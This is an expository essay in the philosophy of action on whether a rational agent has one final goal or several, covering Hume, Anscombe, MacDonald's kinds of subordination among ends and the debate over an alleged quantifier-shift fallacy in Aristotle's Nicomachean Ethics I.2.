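# One final goal or several: how a rational agent's ends fit together

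## What it means to have a final goal

A final goal, or final end, is something that an agent wants for its own sake. An agent is a person, or anything else that acts for reasons. People do most things for the sake of something else. They catch a bus to get to work, for example, and they work to earn money. These chains of reasons seem to end eventually in something the person simply wants. Philosophers have argued since Aristotle, in the fourth century BC, about whether everything a rational agent pursues must serve one unified objective, or whether her final objective can consist of several things, each of which she wants for its own sake. The question belongs to the philosophy of action, which studies what it is to do something for a reason. It also matters to ethics and to decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice.

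### Ends, means and chains of reasons

An *end* is something an agent acts to attain, do or be, such as a house, playing a sonata or being a good father. "Goal" and "objective" mean much the same. A *means* is something the agent does or gets because it helps with an end. The phrase *for the sake of* expresses the link between them, as when a couple save money for the sake of a house. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) set a minimum condition on this link. Someone who says he is doing one thing so that another will happen must treat the admission "but if I do this, that won't happen" as incompatible with his having that intention. A couple who say they are saving for a house, but grant that saving will never get them one, are not saving for the sake of the house.

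The same thing can be a means in one respect and an end in another. The couple may work overtime in order to save, and save in order to buy. Several such links form a *chain of reasons*, a series of ends in which the agent wants each for the sake of the next. We can trace a chain by repeatedly asking "what for?".

In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his 1751 *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, David Hume traces an imaginary man's reasons for exercising. The man exercises to keep his health, and he wants health because sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he can give no reason. Hume says that avoiding pain is "never referred to any other object", meaning that the man doesn't want it for the sake of anything else.

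Hume saw that the man, when asked why he wants health, could also have said that he needs it for his work. He wants to work because he wants money, and he wants money because it buys pleasure. Hume thought it absurd to ask why he wants pleasure. Both answers could be true of the same man, in which case health would belong to two chains of reasons, one ending in the avoidance of pain and the other in pleasure. The questioning does not settle whether those are two ends or one end under two descriptions, and much of the later argument depends on puzzles of this sort.

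Hume and Anscombe both held that a chain of "what for?" questions ends because the question no longer applies, not merely because the man loses patience with his questioner. For Hume, reason can only show what leads to what, and a person's sentiments have to supply what he wants for its own sake. Anscombe thought one can keep asking "what for?" until the man says what is desirable about the thing he wants (a "desirability-characterisation"), after which the question no longer makes sense as a continuation of the series. The end may still be a bad one, as in her example of a Nazi who thinks it befits him to spend his last hour killing Jews. He too has reached the point where "what for?" no longer applies, but his practical reasoning is still open to attack.

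Some actions don't start a chain of reasons. If someone asks why a person is drumming their fingers or humming a tune, "for no particular reason" can be a good answer. Anscombe accepted this answer, but she argued that it could not be the only one anybody ever gave, because without chains of reasons there would be no such thing as intentional action.

### Final, unsubordinated and ultimate ends

In Hume's first chain, the man wants the avoidance of pain for its own sake and not for the sake of anything else. These two features are easy to confuse. The first makes the avoidance of pain a *final end*, which is an end that an agent wants for its own sake, whether or not he also wants it for something further. The second makes it an *unsubordinated end*, which is an end that an agent does not pursue for the sake of any other end.

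An end can be final without being unsubordinated. In *Aristotle on the Best Good*, Vranas (2005) borrows an example from the Aristotle scholar C. D. C. Reeve, in which someone plays the cello for its own sake and also as her part in a string quartet. If the quartet breaks up and she goes on playing alone at home with as much devotion as before, that is good evidence that playing was a final end for her all along. But while the quartet lasted, she also played for its sake, so playing was not an unsubordinated end. Aristotle wrote that people choose honour, pleasure, understanding and the virtues in the same way, both for their own sake and for the sake of happiness.

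A person can want something both for its own sake and for the sake of something further. Some readers find this contradictory because wanting a thing for something further seems to make it a mere tool. Ackrill (1980), in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia*, answered that it need not, because the further thing may consist of the very activities in question. (*Eudaimonia* is Aristotle's word for happiness, or a life that goes well.) For example, MacDonald (1991) pointed out in *Ultimate Ends in Practical Reasoning* that a woman can love her children for their own sake and also because loving them is part of living well. The second reason does not make the children mere tools. One end can serve another in more than one way, and MacDonald named each.

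If an agent wants everything she wants either for itself or for something further, then any end she wants for nothing further must be one she wants for itself. Every unsubordinated end is then final, though many final ends are also subordinate to something else.

An *ultimate end* is one that would satisfy all of an agent's rational desires. To find one, Finnis (1985), in *Practical Reasoning, Human Goods and the End of Man*, proposed a better question to ask instead of "What for?" For any good that can end a chain of reasons, he asked whether a state of affairs in which one had it would be fully satisfactory. Hume's man, free of pain, might well say no, since he could still want company, music, or some work to do. For him, avoiding pain is a final and unsubordinated end, but it falls far short of an ultimate end.

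Whether anyone has an ultimate end is an open question, and in the seventeenth century Thomas Hobbes denied that anyone does. *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics* (Hardie, 1965) quotes his claim that there is no "utmost aim" of the kind the old moral philosophers wrote about, and that happiness is a continual progress of desire from one object to the next. On his view, a person with nothing left to want would no longer be happy.

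An ultimate end in this sense is an aim that could guide an agent's choices. The phrase also has an older, rival meaning. Richardson (1992), in *Degrees of Finality and the Highest Good in Aristotle*, distinguishes the idea of an aim that guides a person's strivings from another idea, which Stoic and Neoplatonic philosophers developed. In that second sense, the ultimate end is the source of value, and everything else is good by contributing to it or sharing in it. The dispute about one goal or several concerns what a rational agent aims at, and someone could take a position on it without having any view about the source of value.

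Authors use these terms differently, which can easily mislead a reader. Hume's "ultimate end" is only the end where a chain stops, which need not be an ultimate end in the sense just given. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Practical Reason* treats "final end" and "ultimate goal" as synonyms. Vranas calls an unsubordinated end "non-instrumental", so, oddly, the cellist's playing counts as instrumental for as long as she has a quartet, however much she loves playing for its own sake.

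### Three questions about where reasons stop

Hume thought that a chain of reasons, in which we want each thing for the sake of another, could not go on forever. Aristotle had similarly said that if people chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on to infinity and desire would be "empty and vain". Vranas points out that a chain can also fail to stop by running in a circle. A man works to earn money, spends the money on food, and eats to keep up his strength for work, so each of his ends serves another. If he also enjoys his dinner for its own sake, the circle contains a final end but still no unsubordinated one, because he also eats in order to work. The question of whether every chain must stop could therefore mean two things: whether it must reach something the agent wants for itself, or whether it must reach something she wants for the sake of nothing else.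 Hume's conclusion, "Something must be desirable on its own account", answers only the first.

Each of a person's chains of reasons may stop without all of them stopping at the same place. A chain stops where the reasons finally run out, which may be beyond a final end, as in the cellist's case. In Finnis's explanation of Aristotle, one chain ends in honour, another in pleasure and another in understanding. *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2*, a short paper on the same passage of Aristotle, describes the possibility as several branching trees of purposes, each with a single highest good at its top. For example, the man who exercises to avoid pain also practises the piano because he loves the music, and visits his sister for her sake. Asking "what for?" about each activity leads to a different stop. Some further end, such as living well, may join the three, but that is a substantial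 claim, and the fact that each chain stops does not establish it. The philosopher John Kleinig calls it contestable whether all of a person's ends fall under one all-encompassing end.

If all the chains do stop at one place, that final end may be simple or composite. People who agree that everybody seeks happiness can disagree about this, because happiness might be a single thing, such as pleasure, or a whole whose parts might include friendship, knowledge and health. Finnis found the same division among religious thinkers. Some identify the last end with one good, the contemplation of God, either as far as this life allows or in a life beyond it. He himself defended "integral human fulfilment", which he described as a manifold of goods. Whether there is one ultimate end and whether that end is simple are separate questions, but they are easy to confuse in argument. Showing that people care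 about more than pleasure gives a reason to doubt that the ultimate end is pleasure, but it has no bearing on whether there is one ultimate end made up of many things.

### Three positions

On the *monolithic conception*, the ultimate end is one thing, and all other ends merely serve it. If that end is pleasure, the agent wants friendship, knowledge and health for the pleasure they bring. On the *aggregate conception*, the ultimate end consists of several final ends organized into a whole. The agent wants friendship, knowledge and health each for its own sake, and also as parts of one good life. *Mere plurality* is the view that an agent may rationally have several final ends that do not combine into any further end. She may want friendship, knowledge and health each for its own sake without also wanting them as parts of something larger.

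The first two positions roughly match the "dominant" end and the "inclusive" end, terms Hardie introduced in his work on Aristotle. The match is rough partly because Hardie was interested in how people plan their lives, and someone can give one object the dominant place in a plan while still caring about other things for their own sake.

It may be hard to tell from a person's behaviour whether she has an aggregate end or merely several ends. Two women might divide their weeks in the same way between friends, study and sport, while only one of them wants the arrangement as a whole as a further end. An aggregate end is more than a list of things a person wants, because a list does not specify how much of each she wants or which takes priority when two conflict.

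MacDonald coined the terms "monolithic" and "aggregate" in answering Anscombe. She had criticised the Aristotelian proof that all of a man's actions have a single final end, because "every action has some end" does not imply "there is some end that every action has". MacDonald set out to defend Thomas Aquinas's thirteenth-century version of the conclusion by distinguishing two kinds of ultimate end. His "weak" ultimate end is a final end in this report's terms, and his "strong" one is an ultimate end, which may be monolithic or aggregate. He argued that each fully rational action is for the sake of at least one weak ultimate end, and that a fully rational person does everything for the sake of a single strong one. He offered both claims as criteria for acting with full rationality, so a survey showing that most people act without any such end would not refute them.

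## The triathlete: three ways one goal can serve another

MacDonald explains how an end can serve something further without becoming merely a means to it. He first sets out where an agent does one thing for the sake of another, then distinguishes the kinds of link there can be between them. Someone who rejects his defence of Aquinas can still use these distinctions.

### The tree of ends

We can map an action by writing it at the bottom of a page, drawing a line up to the end it serves, and drawing another from there to whatever that end serves. MacDonald calls the resulting diagram a tree, and unlike a chain, it can branch. A couple's overtime might pay for both a house and a holiday, and the house might serve both their comfort and their children's schooling.

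He argued that every such tree must contain at least one final end. The lower ends in a tree attract the agent only because of something higher up. The couple work overtime only because they want the house. If every end in the tree depended on another in this way, nothing in it would move them to act. Madden's *The Flourishing Life and the Good Life* (2006), a thesis on Alasdair MacIntyre's ethics, adopts MacDonald's scheme and makes the same point in terms of explanation. Only something that can move the will by itself can explain a rational desire, and an endless series of ends would never reach such a thing. This is a good argument for a modest conclusion, since a tree may still contain several final ends and two trees may share none.

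MacDonald also takes subordination to be *transitive*. If an agent pursues one end for the sake of a second, and the second for the sake of a third, then she pursues the first for the sake of the third. The couple work overtime to save money and save money to buy a house, so they work overtime for the sake of the house. The argument about what moves the will needs something like this, because the end that attracts the couple has to account for actions several steps below it. They need not be thinking of the house while they work, as long as they would arrive at it if someone kept asking them "what for?".

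Vranas showed that a chain of goals can run in a circle, and transitivity then has an odd result. If a man works to eat and eats to work, transitivity implies that he works for the sake of working, even though he may loathe his job. Wanting something for its own sake must therefore mean more than having a chain of goals that leads back to it.

### Instruments, means and constituents

A line on the tree shows that one end serves another, but not how. MacDonald distinguishes three relations that it might stand for.

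In *instrumental subordination*, the agent wants an end only because it helps to secure a further end. For example, someone takes a bitter medicine to get well and doesn't want it for its own sake.

In *subordination as a means*, the agent wants an end for its own sake and also because it helps bring about another end. A man may garden both because he loves it and because it keeps him fit.

In *subordination as a constituent*, the agent wants an end both for its own sake and as part of a larger end. A family may want a long lunch on Christmas Day for its own sake and also as part of a good Christmas.

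These names are unfortunate, because "instrument" and "means" are close to synonyms in ordinary English. The medicine and the gardening both help to cause something else, but the gardener also wants to garden for its own sake. The notes on the paper in *Macdonald, Scott* list the two relations as distinct without explaining the difference. Madden's summary makes it clear by calling one relation "merely instrumental" and applying the other to an end that someone desires both for itself and as a means.

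Subordination as a means and subordination as a constituent are easier to tell apart. We can describe the gardener's fitness fully without mentioning his garden, since fitness is a separate result that he might have got by swimming. The family's good Christmas consists of things like the lunch, so any description of it has to mention them. Madden finds a similar contrast in medicine between plaster casts and drugs, which are instruments, and a doctor's relationship with her patients, which is worth having in itself and also forms part of the ultimate end.

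*Choosing Ends* (Schmidtz 2008) borrows from both MacDonald and Ackrill, and shows how the same activity can have different places in a person's tree. Schmidtz imagines waking up wanting to go for a two-mile run. He might want to run for its own sake, or because he wants to be healthy. He might also want some aerobic exercise. Running two miles *is* getting some exercise, so the run is not exactly a means to the exercise. Schmidtz calls the run a "constitutive end" in this last case.

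His term covers more than MacDonald's "constituent" does. A man who runs to get some exercise need not enjoy running, and the run may be all of his exercise rather than part of it. Schmidtz recognises the second point in a footnote about clothes, where putting on a suit is a specific way of being well dressed, while putting on a tie is one part of putting on a suit. MacDonald has a separate name for the relation between the suit and being well dressed.

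### Making a vague end definite

In *subordination as a specification*, the agent pursues a definite end as the concrete form of a vaguer one. MacDonald's example is someone who wants to attain political power and sets out to win the mayoral race. Nobody can act on the goal of political power without first deciding what sort of power to seek, and where. In her case, attaining power consists in winning the race.

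Winning the election looks more like an instrument for getting power than a form of it, since a candidate who wins in November and takes office in January has no power in December. Being mayor would be a cleaner specification. The relation is still common, and MacDonald (2007) gives a better example of it in a later article on Aquinas. Someone intends to make regular exercise part of her life. She decides that walking to work would be a good way to do this, and then sees that she will have to get up earlier. Walking to work is the form that regular exercise takes in her life, and getting up earlier is an instrument for walking to work. The two steps of her reasoning look alike, but she is looking for something that will help bring about an end only in the second.

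Aquinas compared this kind of reasoning to the work of a builder, who has to give the general form of a house some particular shape. MacDonald applies the idea to our ultimate ends. On his reading of Aquinas, people begin with highly abstract ends, such as happiness or the complete good, and have to deliberate about what these consist in. One person might decide that happiness is a life with a suitable balance of pleasure and virtue. Deliberation then includes working out what our ends are, as well as how to achieve them. *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), a Harvard dissertation that draws on Aristotle and Kant, similarly argues that people can specify their ends rationally, and that it often helps to do so before trying to act on them.

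Specification allows a person to have an ultimate end before she knows what it consists of. This helps those who think that all rational people share an ultimate end, since rational people plainly don't share a detailed plan. But if "living well" can stand for whatever a person eventually decides to pursue, then saying that she pursues everything for the sake of living well may tell us very little about her.

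### The triathlete's tree

MacDonald brought these distinctions together in a long example about a triathlete, using all four relations and three sorts of end: merely instrumental, final and ultimate. A triathlon is a race in which each competitor swims, cycles and then runs. The triathlete in the table below follows the same plan, but her habits are invented.

| What she pursues | For the sake of | Relation |
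|---|---|---|
| Setting her alarm for five | Doing drills in the pool before work | Instrumental |
| Doing drills in the pool, which bore her | Swimming well in the race | Instrumental |
| Going for a Sunday run with friends, which she loves | Running well in the race | As a means |
| Swimming, cycling and running well in the race, each of which she also wants for itself | Completing the triathlon in July | As a constituent |
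| Completing the triathlon in July | Achieving something in sport | As a specification |
| Achieving something in sport, which she also wants for itself | Living well | As a constituent |

Since subordination is transitive, she sets her alarm for the sake of living well. This only means that repeatedly asking why would lead from the alarm to living well, not that the alarm is a part of it. Transitivity preserves only the fact that she does one thing for the sake of another, and the kind of link can change at every step. The alarm is an instrument for the drills, and it remains only an instrument for everything above them, although some of the higher links join parts to wholes.

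The table leaves out a second goal that the Sunday run serves. She runs with her friends partly because time with them is part of the friendship, and the friendship is part of living well. So the run serves the race as a means and the friendship as a constituent. She will probably keep going after the race is over, although someone who saw only her training diary would predict that she will stop.

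The last row of the table is the disputed one. A defender of mere plurality could accept every row but this one. On that view, the triathlete wants to achieve something in sport and also wants her friendships, and the two belong to separate trees with nothing above them. A defender of the monolithic conception might keep the last row but relabel it, so that sport would serve living well only as an instrument, perhaps for the pleasure it brings. The example illustrates what it would be for a person's ends to form one whole, but it doesn't establish that a rational person's ends must do so. MacDonald gave a separate argument for that claim.

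### Three tests

It is often hard to tell which relation holds in a real case, and people can be mistaken about their own reasons. Three questions help. They are not part of MacDonald's scheme, although some of Schmidtz's examples support them.

We can test whether an end is merely instrumental by asking whether the agent would still want it if the further end were out of reach. Suppose the organisers cancel the July race and the triathlete knows she will never enter another. She gives up the drills but still turns up on Sunday to run with her friends, so the drills were merely instrumental and the run was not. Schmidtz gives a similar example of Kate, who might want to become a surgeon only for the prestige. If she stops caring about prestige, she loses her reason to become a surgeon.

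This test can mislead when a person's reasons have changed over time. Schmidtz points out that someone may adopt an end for one reason and pursue it for another. He may have cultivated a love of writing partly because it would help him get a university job, yet he thinks he could still want to write after he retires. MacDonald suggested to him that when we choose something as a final end, we already take it to be good in itself, so our grounds for choosing it must be the same as our grounds for pursuing it. Schmidtz replied that these grounds can at least conceivably differ, as they do in his own case, so if they never did, that would be a fact about human psychology and would not follow from the meanings of the words. His reply seems right. The test concerns why the agent wants the end now, not how she came to want it.

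*Would an easier substitute do as well?* If some easier exercise improved the triathlete's stroke just as much, she would drop the drills without regret. A treadmill might build the same stamina as her Sunday run, and she could accept it as training, but she would miss the run. So a substitute may do just as well for the race but not for her, which is what we should expect when an end is subordinate as a means.

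Willingness to accept a substitute doesn't prove that an end is a mere instrument, because a specification can be just as replaceable. When all Schmidtz wants is some aerobic exercise, he will consider using his exercise bicycle instead of running. He compares the two by how easy they are on his knees, how long they take, and whether the noise of the bicycle will bother the neighbours.

*Does attaining the end already count as attaining part of the further end?* The triathlete has done part of the triathlon when she finishes the swim in July, but a Sunday run in May makes her fitter without being part of the race. This question therefore distinguishes a constituent, such as the swim, from a means, such as the run. The question about cancelling the race could not do that, because she might go on wanting either. With a specification, she attains the whole of the further end. If completing the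 July triathlon is her specific version of achieving something in sport, then she has achieved something in sport when she crosses the line.

A constituent in MacDonald's sense must be part of the larger goal, and the agent must also want it for its own sake. Putting on a tie is part of putting on a suit, but many men who wear suits dislike ties and would not want to put one on otherwise. It is therefore best to ask both whether something is part of the goal and whether the agent would still want it apart from that goal.

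### Why an aggregate end needs constituents

If instrumental subordination were the only kind, an agent would want whatever served a further end only as a means to that end. Anyone who thought that all of a rational person's ends served one ultimate end would then have to accept that she wanted friendship, knowledge and health only as means to it, not for their own sakes.

Subordination as a means would remove the contradiction, but it would not give us an aggregate. The agent could want friendship both for its own sake and because it helped to bring about living well. But living well would then be a separate result, as fitness is for the gardener, and we would still have to ask what it was. It might be a single feeling of contentment that friendship, knowledge and health all produce. Her highest goal would then be one simple thing, even though she also valued friendship, knowledge and health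 for themselves.

Only the constituent relation lets the ultimate end consist of the final ends below it. MacDonald makes this point when he writes that the possibility of an aggregate view "requires us to distinguish three different relations of subordination among ends". Madden borrows MacDonald's example of an ultimate end made up of pleasure, tranquillity, the primary natural goods and virtue. Someone might want each of these for its own sake, but she would still want more if she had only one of them. If the whole is her ultimate end, having it would leave her with nothing more to want. She can therefore have a reason to want a part because it belongs to the whole, and still want it for its own sake.

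The same point applies to theories that make happiness an agent's ultimate end. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* observes that, on such a theory, her particular ends need not all be instruments for getting happiness. Some of them might constitute happiness, and these could be final ends in their own right. So even if someone does everything for the sake of happiness, it doesn't follow that she cares about nothing else.

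The constituent relation makes the aggregate conception consistent, but it does not settle conflicts between the parts. Madden notes that an aggregate end can contain conflicts at every level, because nobody can maximise every good at once. For example, because the triathlete gets up early, she loses evenings she might have spent with her friends.

### The cellist and her quartet

The cellist in Vranas's example, who loves playing for itself and also plays for the sake of her quartet, is harder to classify than the triathlete. At first, her playing seems subordinate to the quartet as a constituent, because when she plays her part on Thursday evening, she does part of what the quartet does that evening.

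Suppose a cellist plays in a quartet on Thursdays, and a better cellist is free to replace her. If her further end is for the quartet to play as well as possible, she has a reason to give up her chair. If it is for the four of them to make music together, nobody can take her place. Her playing is part of the performance in both cases, so whether a constituent is replaceable depends on exactly what the larger end is. She may never have had to decide which of the two ends she cares about.

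Two ends can also be related in more than one way. The cellist's playing on Thursdays is part of the quartet's life together, and it also keeps the quartet in existence, since the other three would disband if she stopped coming. Her playing is therefore subordinate to the quartet's life together both as a constituent and as a means. The small fee helps with her rent, so her playing is subordinate to that end as a means too, but it is not merely instrumental, because she loves playing. Carrying the cello up three flights of stairs is merely instrumental. If she joined the quartet after years of vaguely wanting to do something with music, playing in it is also the specification of that older wish.

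So the labels apply to the links between ends, not to activities. Whether playing the cello is a means or a constituent depends on which further end we are asking about, and even then it may be both. Schmidtz likewise allows his categories to overlap, since a person can run two miles for the sake of running and for his health. The links can also conflict. If the other players want to perform a popular arrangement to fill the hall, and the cellist finds it dull, her wish to keep the quartet going gives her a reason to play it but her love of playing does not. The tree shows why she is torn, but she still has to decide how much each end matters to her.

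## Aristotle's argument for a single highest good

The triathlete's tree has one end at the top only because of the last, disputed row of the table. Many readers have thought that a single sentence near the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle's best-known work on how to live, was his attempt to prove that there must be such an end. Scholars refer to the sentence by its lines in the standard Greek edition, 1094a18–22, and have disagreed for decades about whether it contains an elementary mistake in logic.

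### The sentence

Aristotle supposes that there is some end we want for its own sake, and that we want everything else for the sake of it (the *single-end clause*). He also supposes that we do not choose everything for the sake of something else (the *stopping clause*), because if we did, the process would go on to infinity and our desire would be empty and vain. If both clauses hold, he concludes, this end must be "the good and the chief good".

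The single-end clause makes a much stronger claim than the stopping clause, but Aristotle gives no reason for it in the sentence. A reader looking for a proof of a highest good may therefore suspect that he meant the stopping clause to provide one.

### The charge of fallacy

Anscombe read him that way. As Green (2015), in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift*, sets out her charge, Aristotle moves from "All chains of means to ends must terminate somewhere" to "There is somewhere where all chains must stop". The philosopher Peter Geach made the same accusation in a 1958 paper called "History of a Fallacy". We can put the two claims in symbols by writing S(x, y) for "chain x stops at end y":

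∀x ∃y S(x, y)

∃y ∀x S(x, y)

The upper line means that for every chain there is some end at which it stops. The lower line means that there is some end at which every chain stops. Logicians call "every" and "some" quantifiers, and inferring the lower line from the upper one is a *quantifier shift*. In Green's example, a man hears that all fathers have a child and infers that there is a child whom all fathers have.

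Suppose a woman has just three chains of reasons:

- She oils her bicycle so that she can ride to the lake, and she rides there to swim, which she loves.
- She buys flour to bake a cake, and she bakes it to make her father happy on his birthday.
- She learns Greek verbs in order to read Homer, and she wants to understand Homer for its own sake.

Her chains of reasons all stop, one at swimming, one at her father's happiness and one at understanding Homer. Her reasons are neither infinite nor empty. If Aristotle thought that there must be a single end because every chain stops, she is a counterexample.

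It is less clear that he did think so. Ackrill, whom Vranas quotes at length, makes the best case for the charge. He argued that if the stopping clause were merely a true remark, it would be "absurdly placed and serve no purpose". He thought the only natural way to make sense of the sentence was to take "we choose everything for the sake of something else" as the sole alternative to there being a single end, so that ruling it out would prove there is one. But the woman's three chains show another alternative, so on Ackrill's reading Aristotle made a mistake.

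This reading also makes the stopping clause stronger than it is. Vranas notes that the clause, taken literally, denies only that we choose *everything* for the sake of something else. It would be true if we chose just one end not for the sake of anything else, even if all our other chains never ended. Commentators usually write as though Aristotle had claimed that every chain stops, probably because they think his reason for the clause would support the stronger claim.

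Some critics find the fallacy earlier, in the opening line of the *Ethics*. Aristotle writes that every art, inquiry, action and pursuit seems to aim at some good, and that people have therefore rightly declared the good to be "that at which all things aim". Reeve compares this to reasoning that each boy loves a girl, so there is one girl all boys love, though he thinks the later sentence suggests a way to defend it. Feser (2011), in *On some alleged quantifier shift fallacies, Part III*, prefers a defence by David Oderberg. Every material object has some colour, so there is a property, being coloured, that every material object has. This inference is valid and doesn't imply that everything is the same colour. In the same way, all pursuits might aim at goodness without aiming at the same good thing.

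Oderberg's defence is plausible for the opening line but does not help with the later sentence. As Green points out, Aristotle is discussing an end for whose sake we want everything else in that sentence. That sounds like a definite end rather than a general property that swimming and Homer share.

### Reading the single end as a supposition

The simplest defence is that Aristotle never tried to prove the single-end clause, since he wrote "if". Hardie held that Aristotle does not prove here that there is only one end desired for itself, and need not be read as claiming to. On Hardie's reading, Aristotle correctly points out that if we want some things but not for themselves, we must want something for itself. He also suggests that if there were only one such thing, knowing it would help us to live well, as a target helps an archer. Richard Kraut also treats the single end as a supposition.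 Michael Pakaluk, whom Feser quotes, reads the sentence as a definition of the best thing, which leaves open whether anything fits the definition.

A later chapter, I.7, gives this defence some support. Aristotle writes there that if everything we do has one end, that end will be the good we can achieve by action, and that if there are more ends than one, the good will be these. He would hardly have written this if he thought he had already proved there was only one. Ackrill replied that Aristotle drops the "if" immediately after the disputed sentence, where he talks about the great influence that knowledge of this good has on life. Green answers that the phrases Ackrill relies on come from a question and from a sentence beginning "If so". Vranas finds the evidence inconclusive, since Aristotle might still be only supposing that the best good exists.

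If Aristotle merely supposes that there is a single end, we still need to know why he includes the stopping clause. Finnis answers by taking that clause first, as the modest claim that every chain has a stopping point, though not necessarily the same one as other chains. The single-end clause then raises a further possibility, that we choose even these stopping points partly for the sake of a single end, which would be the highest good. In the example, the woman would want to swim, to please her father and to understand Homer each for its own sake, and she would also want all three for the sake of something else.

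Finnis thinks Aristotle justifies his supposition of a single highest good in I.7, where he introduces happiness as that good. Happiness there is simply the idea of a fully satisfactory life, one that lacks nothing and is the point of all our choices. Finnis argues that, given this idea, we can say people choose honour, pleasure, understanding and virtue both for their own sake and for the sake of happiness.

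But defining such an end does not show that anybody has it. Even if we define a fully satisfactory life as the point of all choices, the woman may have gone to the lake just to swim. Finnis concedes that Aristotle says people choose these goods for the sake of happiness "but offers no argument to prove it", and he turns to Aquinas for one.

### Taking both clauses together

In 1981 Michael Wedin suggested reading the stopping clause as a condition in addition to the single-end clause. Ackrill had earlier written that nobody would suggest this reading. Vranas, who could find only one later author who mentioned Wedin's paper, developed the idea into a short theorem.

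He writes P(x, y) for "we pursue x for the sake of y". A *universal end* is one for whose sake we pursue every end, including itself. What he calls a "non-instrumental" end is an unsubordinated end. In these terms, the single-end clause is the claim that there is a universal end, and the stopping clause is the claim that there is an unsubordinated one:

Single-end clause: ∃x ∀y P(y, x)

Stopping clause: ∃x ∀y (y ≠ x → ¬P(x, y))

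Neither claim implies the other. The woman with three chains has three unsubordinated ends but no universal end, since she doesn't swim for the sake of Homer. The opposite case would be a potter whose only two ends are making pots and teaching. He makes pots partly so that he can teach well, teaches partly to improve his pots, and also loves each for itself. Both ends are universal, because he pursues everything for the sake of each. But neither is unsubordinated, and it would be odd to call either *the* best good.

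Vranas's theorem is that if there is a universal end and there is also an unsubordinated end, then there is exactly one of each, and they are the same end. The proof takes a few lines:

1. Let *u* be a universal end. We pursue every other end for the sake of *u*, so no other end is unsubordinated.
2. Some end is unsubordinated, and *u* is the only candidate left. So *u* is unsubordinated, and nothing else is.
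3. Suppose there were a second universal end, *v*. We would pursue everything for the sake of *v*, including *u*. But we pursue *u* for the sake of no other end, so there is no such *v*.

The stopping clause now excludes both ties like the potter's and the possibility that we pursue the universal end for the sake of something further. Both exclusions matter if Aristotle is to call this end the best good. Wedin had proved only that the end is unique, and Vranas added that we do not pursue it for the sake of anything else.

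The theorem is also consistent with Aristotle's remark that we choose honour, pleasure, understanding and every virtue for themselves. All of these can be final ends, as long as every end but one is subordinate to another.

Green reaches a similar reading from the wording. Aristotle joins the clauses with "and", and anyone who derives one from the other has to ignore that word. *Revisiting the Boy-and-Girl Fallacy at Nicomachean Ethics I 2* (2021) argues instead that the fallacy disappears if we read the sentence's conclusion as the manuscript Marcianus 213 suggests. Vranas's solution has the advantage of working with the ordinary text. He also leaves open whether Aristotle supposes the two clauses or asserts them, since the theorem holds either way.

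### Ends that run in a circle

Although the theorem is valid, Vranas found a gap in the reason Aristotle gives for the stopping clause, which is that the process would otherwise go on to infinity. Vranas's counterexample has three members. We pursue *a* for the sake of *b*, *b* for the sake of *c*, and *c* for the sake of *a*:

P(a, b) and P(b, c) and P(c, a)

Three ends can form a circle in which we choose each for the sake of the next. A man who works to eat and eats to work is in a similar circle. So even if no chain of reasons is infinite, it doesn't follow that there is an end we don't choose for the sake of something else. Assuming that people have infinitely many ends wouldn't help, because those ends could form infinitely many circles of three. Vranas thinks the mistake in this inference is subtle enough to be forgivable, and he lists several commentators who seem to have missed it,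 arguably including Aquinas.

Wedin tried to close the gap by pointing out that in the *Physics* Aristotle calls a process infinite when it returns on itself, so a circle of ends would be infinite too. Vranas objects that an end we pursue for its own sake also returns on itself, as a circle with one member, and Aristotle plainly accepts such ends.

Sarah Broadie and Christopher Rowe suggested another reply. If my desires formed a circle, I could get everything I desire and still gain nothing I really want, because I would want none of it for its own sake. This is a good objection to the life of someone who wants everything only as a means, but it doesn't work against the potter, who loves both of his ends even though each is subordinate to another.

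Kraut solves the problem by ruling out circles altogether. He argues that if we want one thing for the sake of another, the other must be more desirable, and two things cannot each be more desirable than the other. Vranas replies that nothing is more desirable than itself either, so Kraut's principle would prevent us from wanting anything for its own sake. Kraut could answer that his principle applies only between different ends. That seems reasonable, since wanting something for itself differs from wanting one thing for the sake of another. But the principle looks doubtful even between different ends. Hardie noticed that riders use bridles and that bridle-makers may ride to work, so two activities can serve each other without either being better.

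Kraut's solution also has a drawback for anyone who likes the theorem. Vranas proves that if "for the sake of" is transitive, and no two different ends are each for the sake of the other, then a universal end would be unique and unsubordinated even without the stopping clause. The clause would again be redundant, which was Ackrill's original complaint.

Green thinks Vranas has missed the point, because Aristotle included the stopping clause to exclude circles, which would leave action with nothing to aim at. Green may be right about what Aristotle intended, but Vranas questions the reason Aristotle gives for the clause. Avoiding an infinite series, the reason Aristotle gives, doesn't require excluding finite circles.

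Even a truly infinite series need not be objectionable. Duncombe (2023), in *Infinite Regress Arguments as per impossibile Arguments in Aristotle*, argues that Aristotle did not reject all infinite series. Aristotle accepted that time, number and the division of magnitudes are infinite in a sense, so each of his regress arguments needs its own reason why the series in question is impossible. In the argument for a highest good, the reason would have to be that desire becomes empty and vain. Coren (2018), in *Making Sense of the Sentence*, says that this claim appears to be false as it stands, though plausible about ordinary human lives and psychology. A walker might climb each hill both for the view and to reach the next hill, and her desires would not be empty even if the hills never ended. Hobbes thought that happiness was much like this.

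### What would establish a single end

Aristotle's reason for the stopping clause fails, but the clause may still be true, since most people probably do have some end that they pursue for nothing further. A defender of mere plurality rejects the single-end clause, which the theorem takes as a premise. So the sentence shows only that if a universal end exists and some end is unsubordinated, then there is exactly one universal end, and we pursue it for the sake of nothing else.

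Aristotle begins an argument for the single-end clause in the lines around the sentence. Bridle-making serves riding, and riding serves the art of the general. He says we pursue the ends of the lower arts for the sake of the higher ones, and he claims that political science rules over all the others. Vranas shows that this could yield a valid argument. If every chain of pursuits leads up to one ruling pursuit, and that pursuit has just one end, which we want for itself, then that end is universal.

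Our pursuits probably aren't arranged like this. Hardie points out that riding has uses outside war and that people enjoy it. A general may be entitled to command riders, but someone who rides on her day off isn't riding for the sake of victory. Similarly, political science may regulate every pursuit in a city without supplying everyone's reason for pursuing it. Vranas himself suggests that Aristotle may have regarded the argument as preliminary and incomplete.

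Another option is to weaken the single-end clause. *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2* takes "everything else" to cover only the other ends in the same tree, so someone with several trees could have several best goods. This reading would fit the woman with three chains, but it would not give her a single highest good. It is also a slightly less natural reading of the Greek, since Vranas notes that scholars standardly take Aristotle's phrase "the others" to mean all the others.

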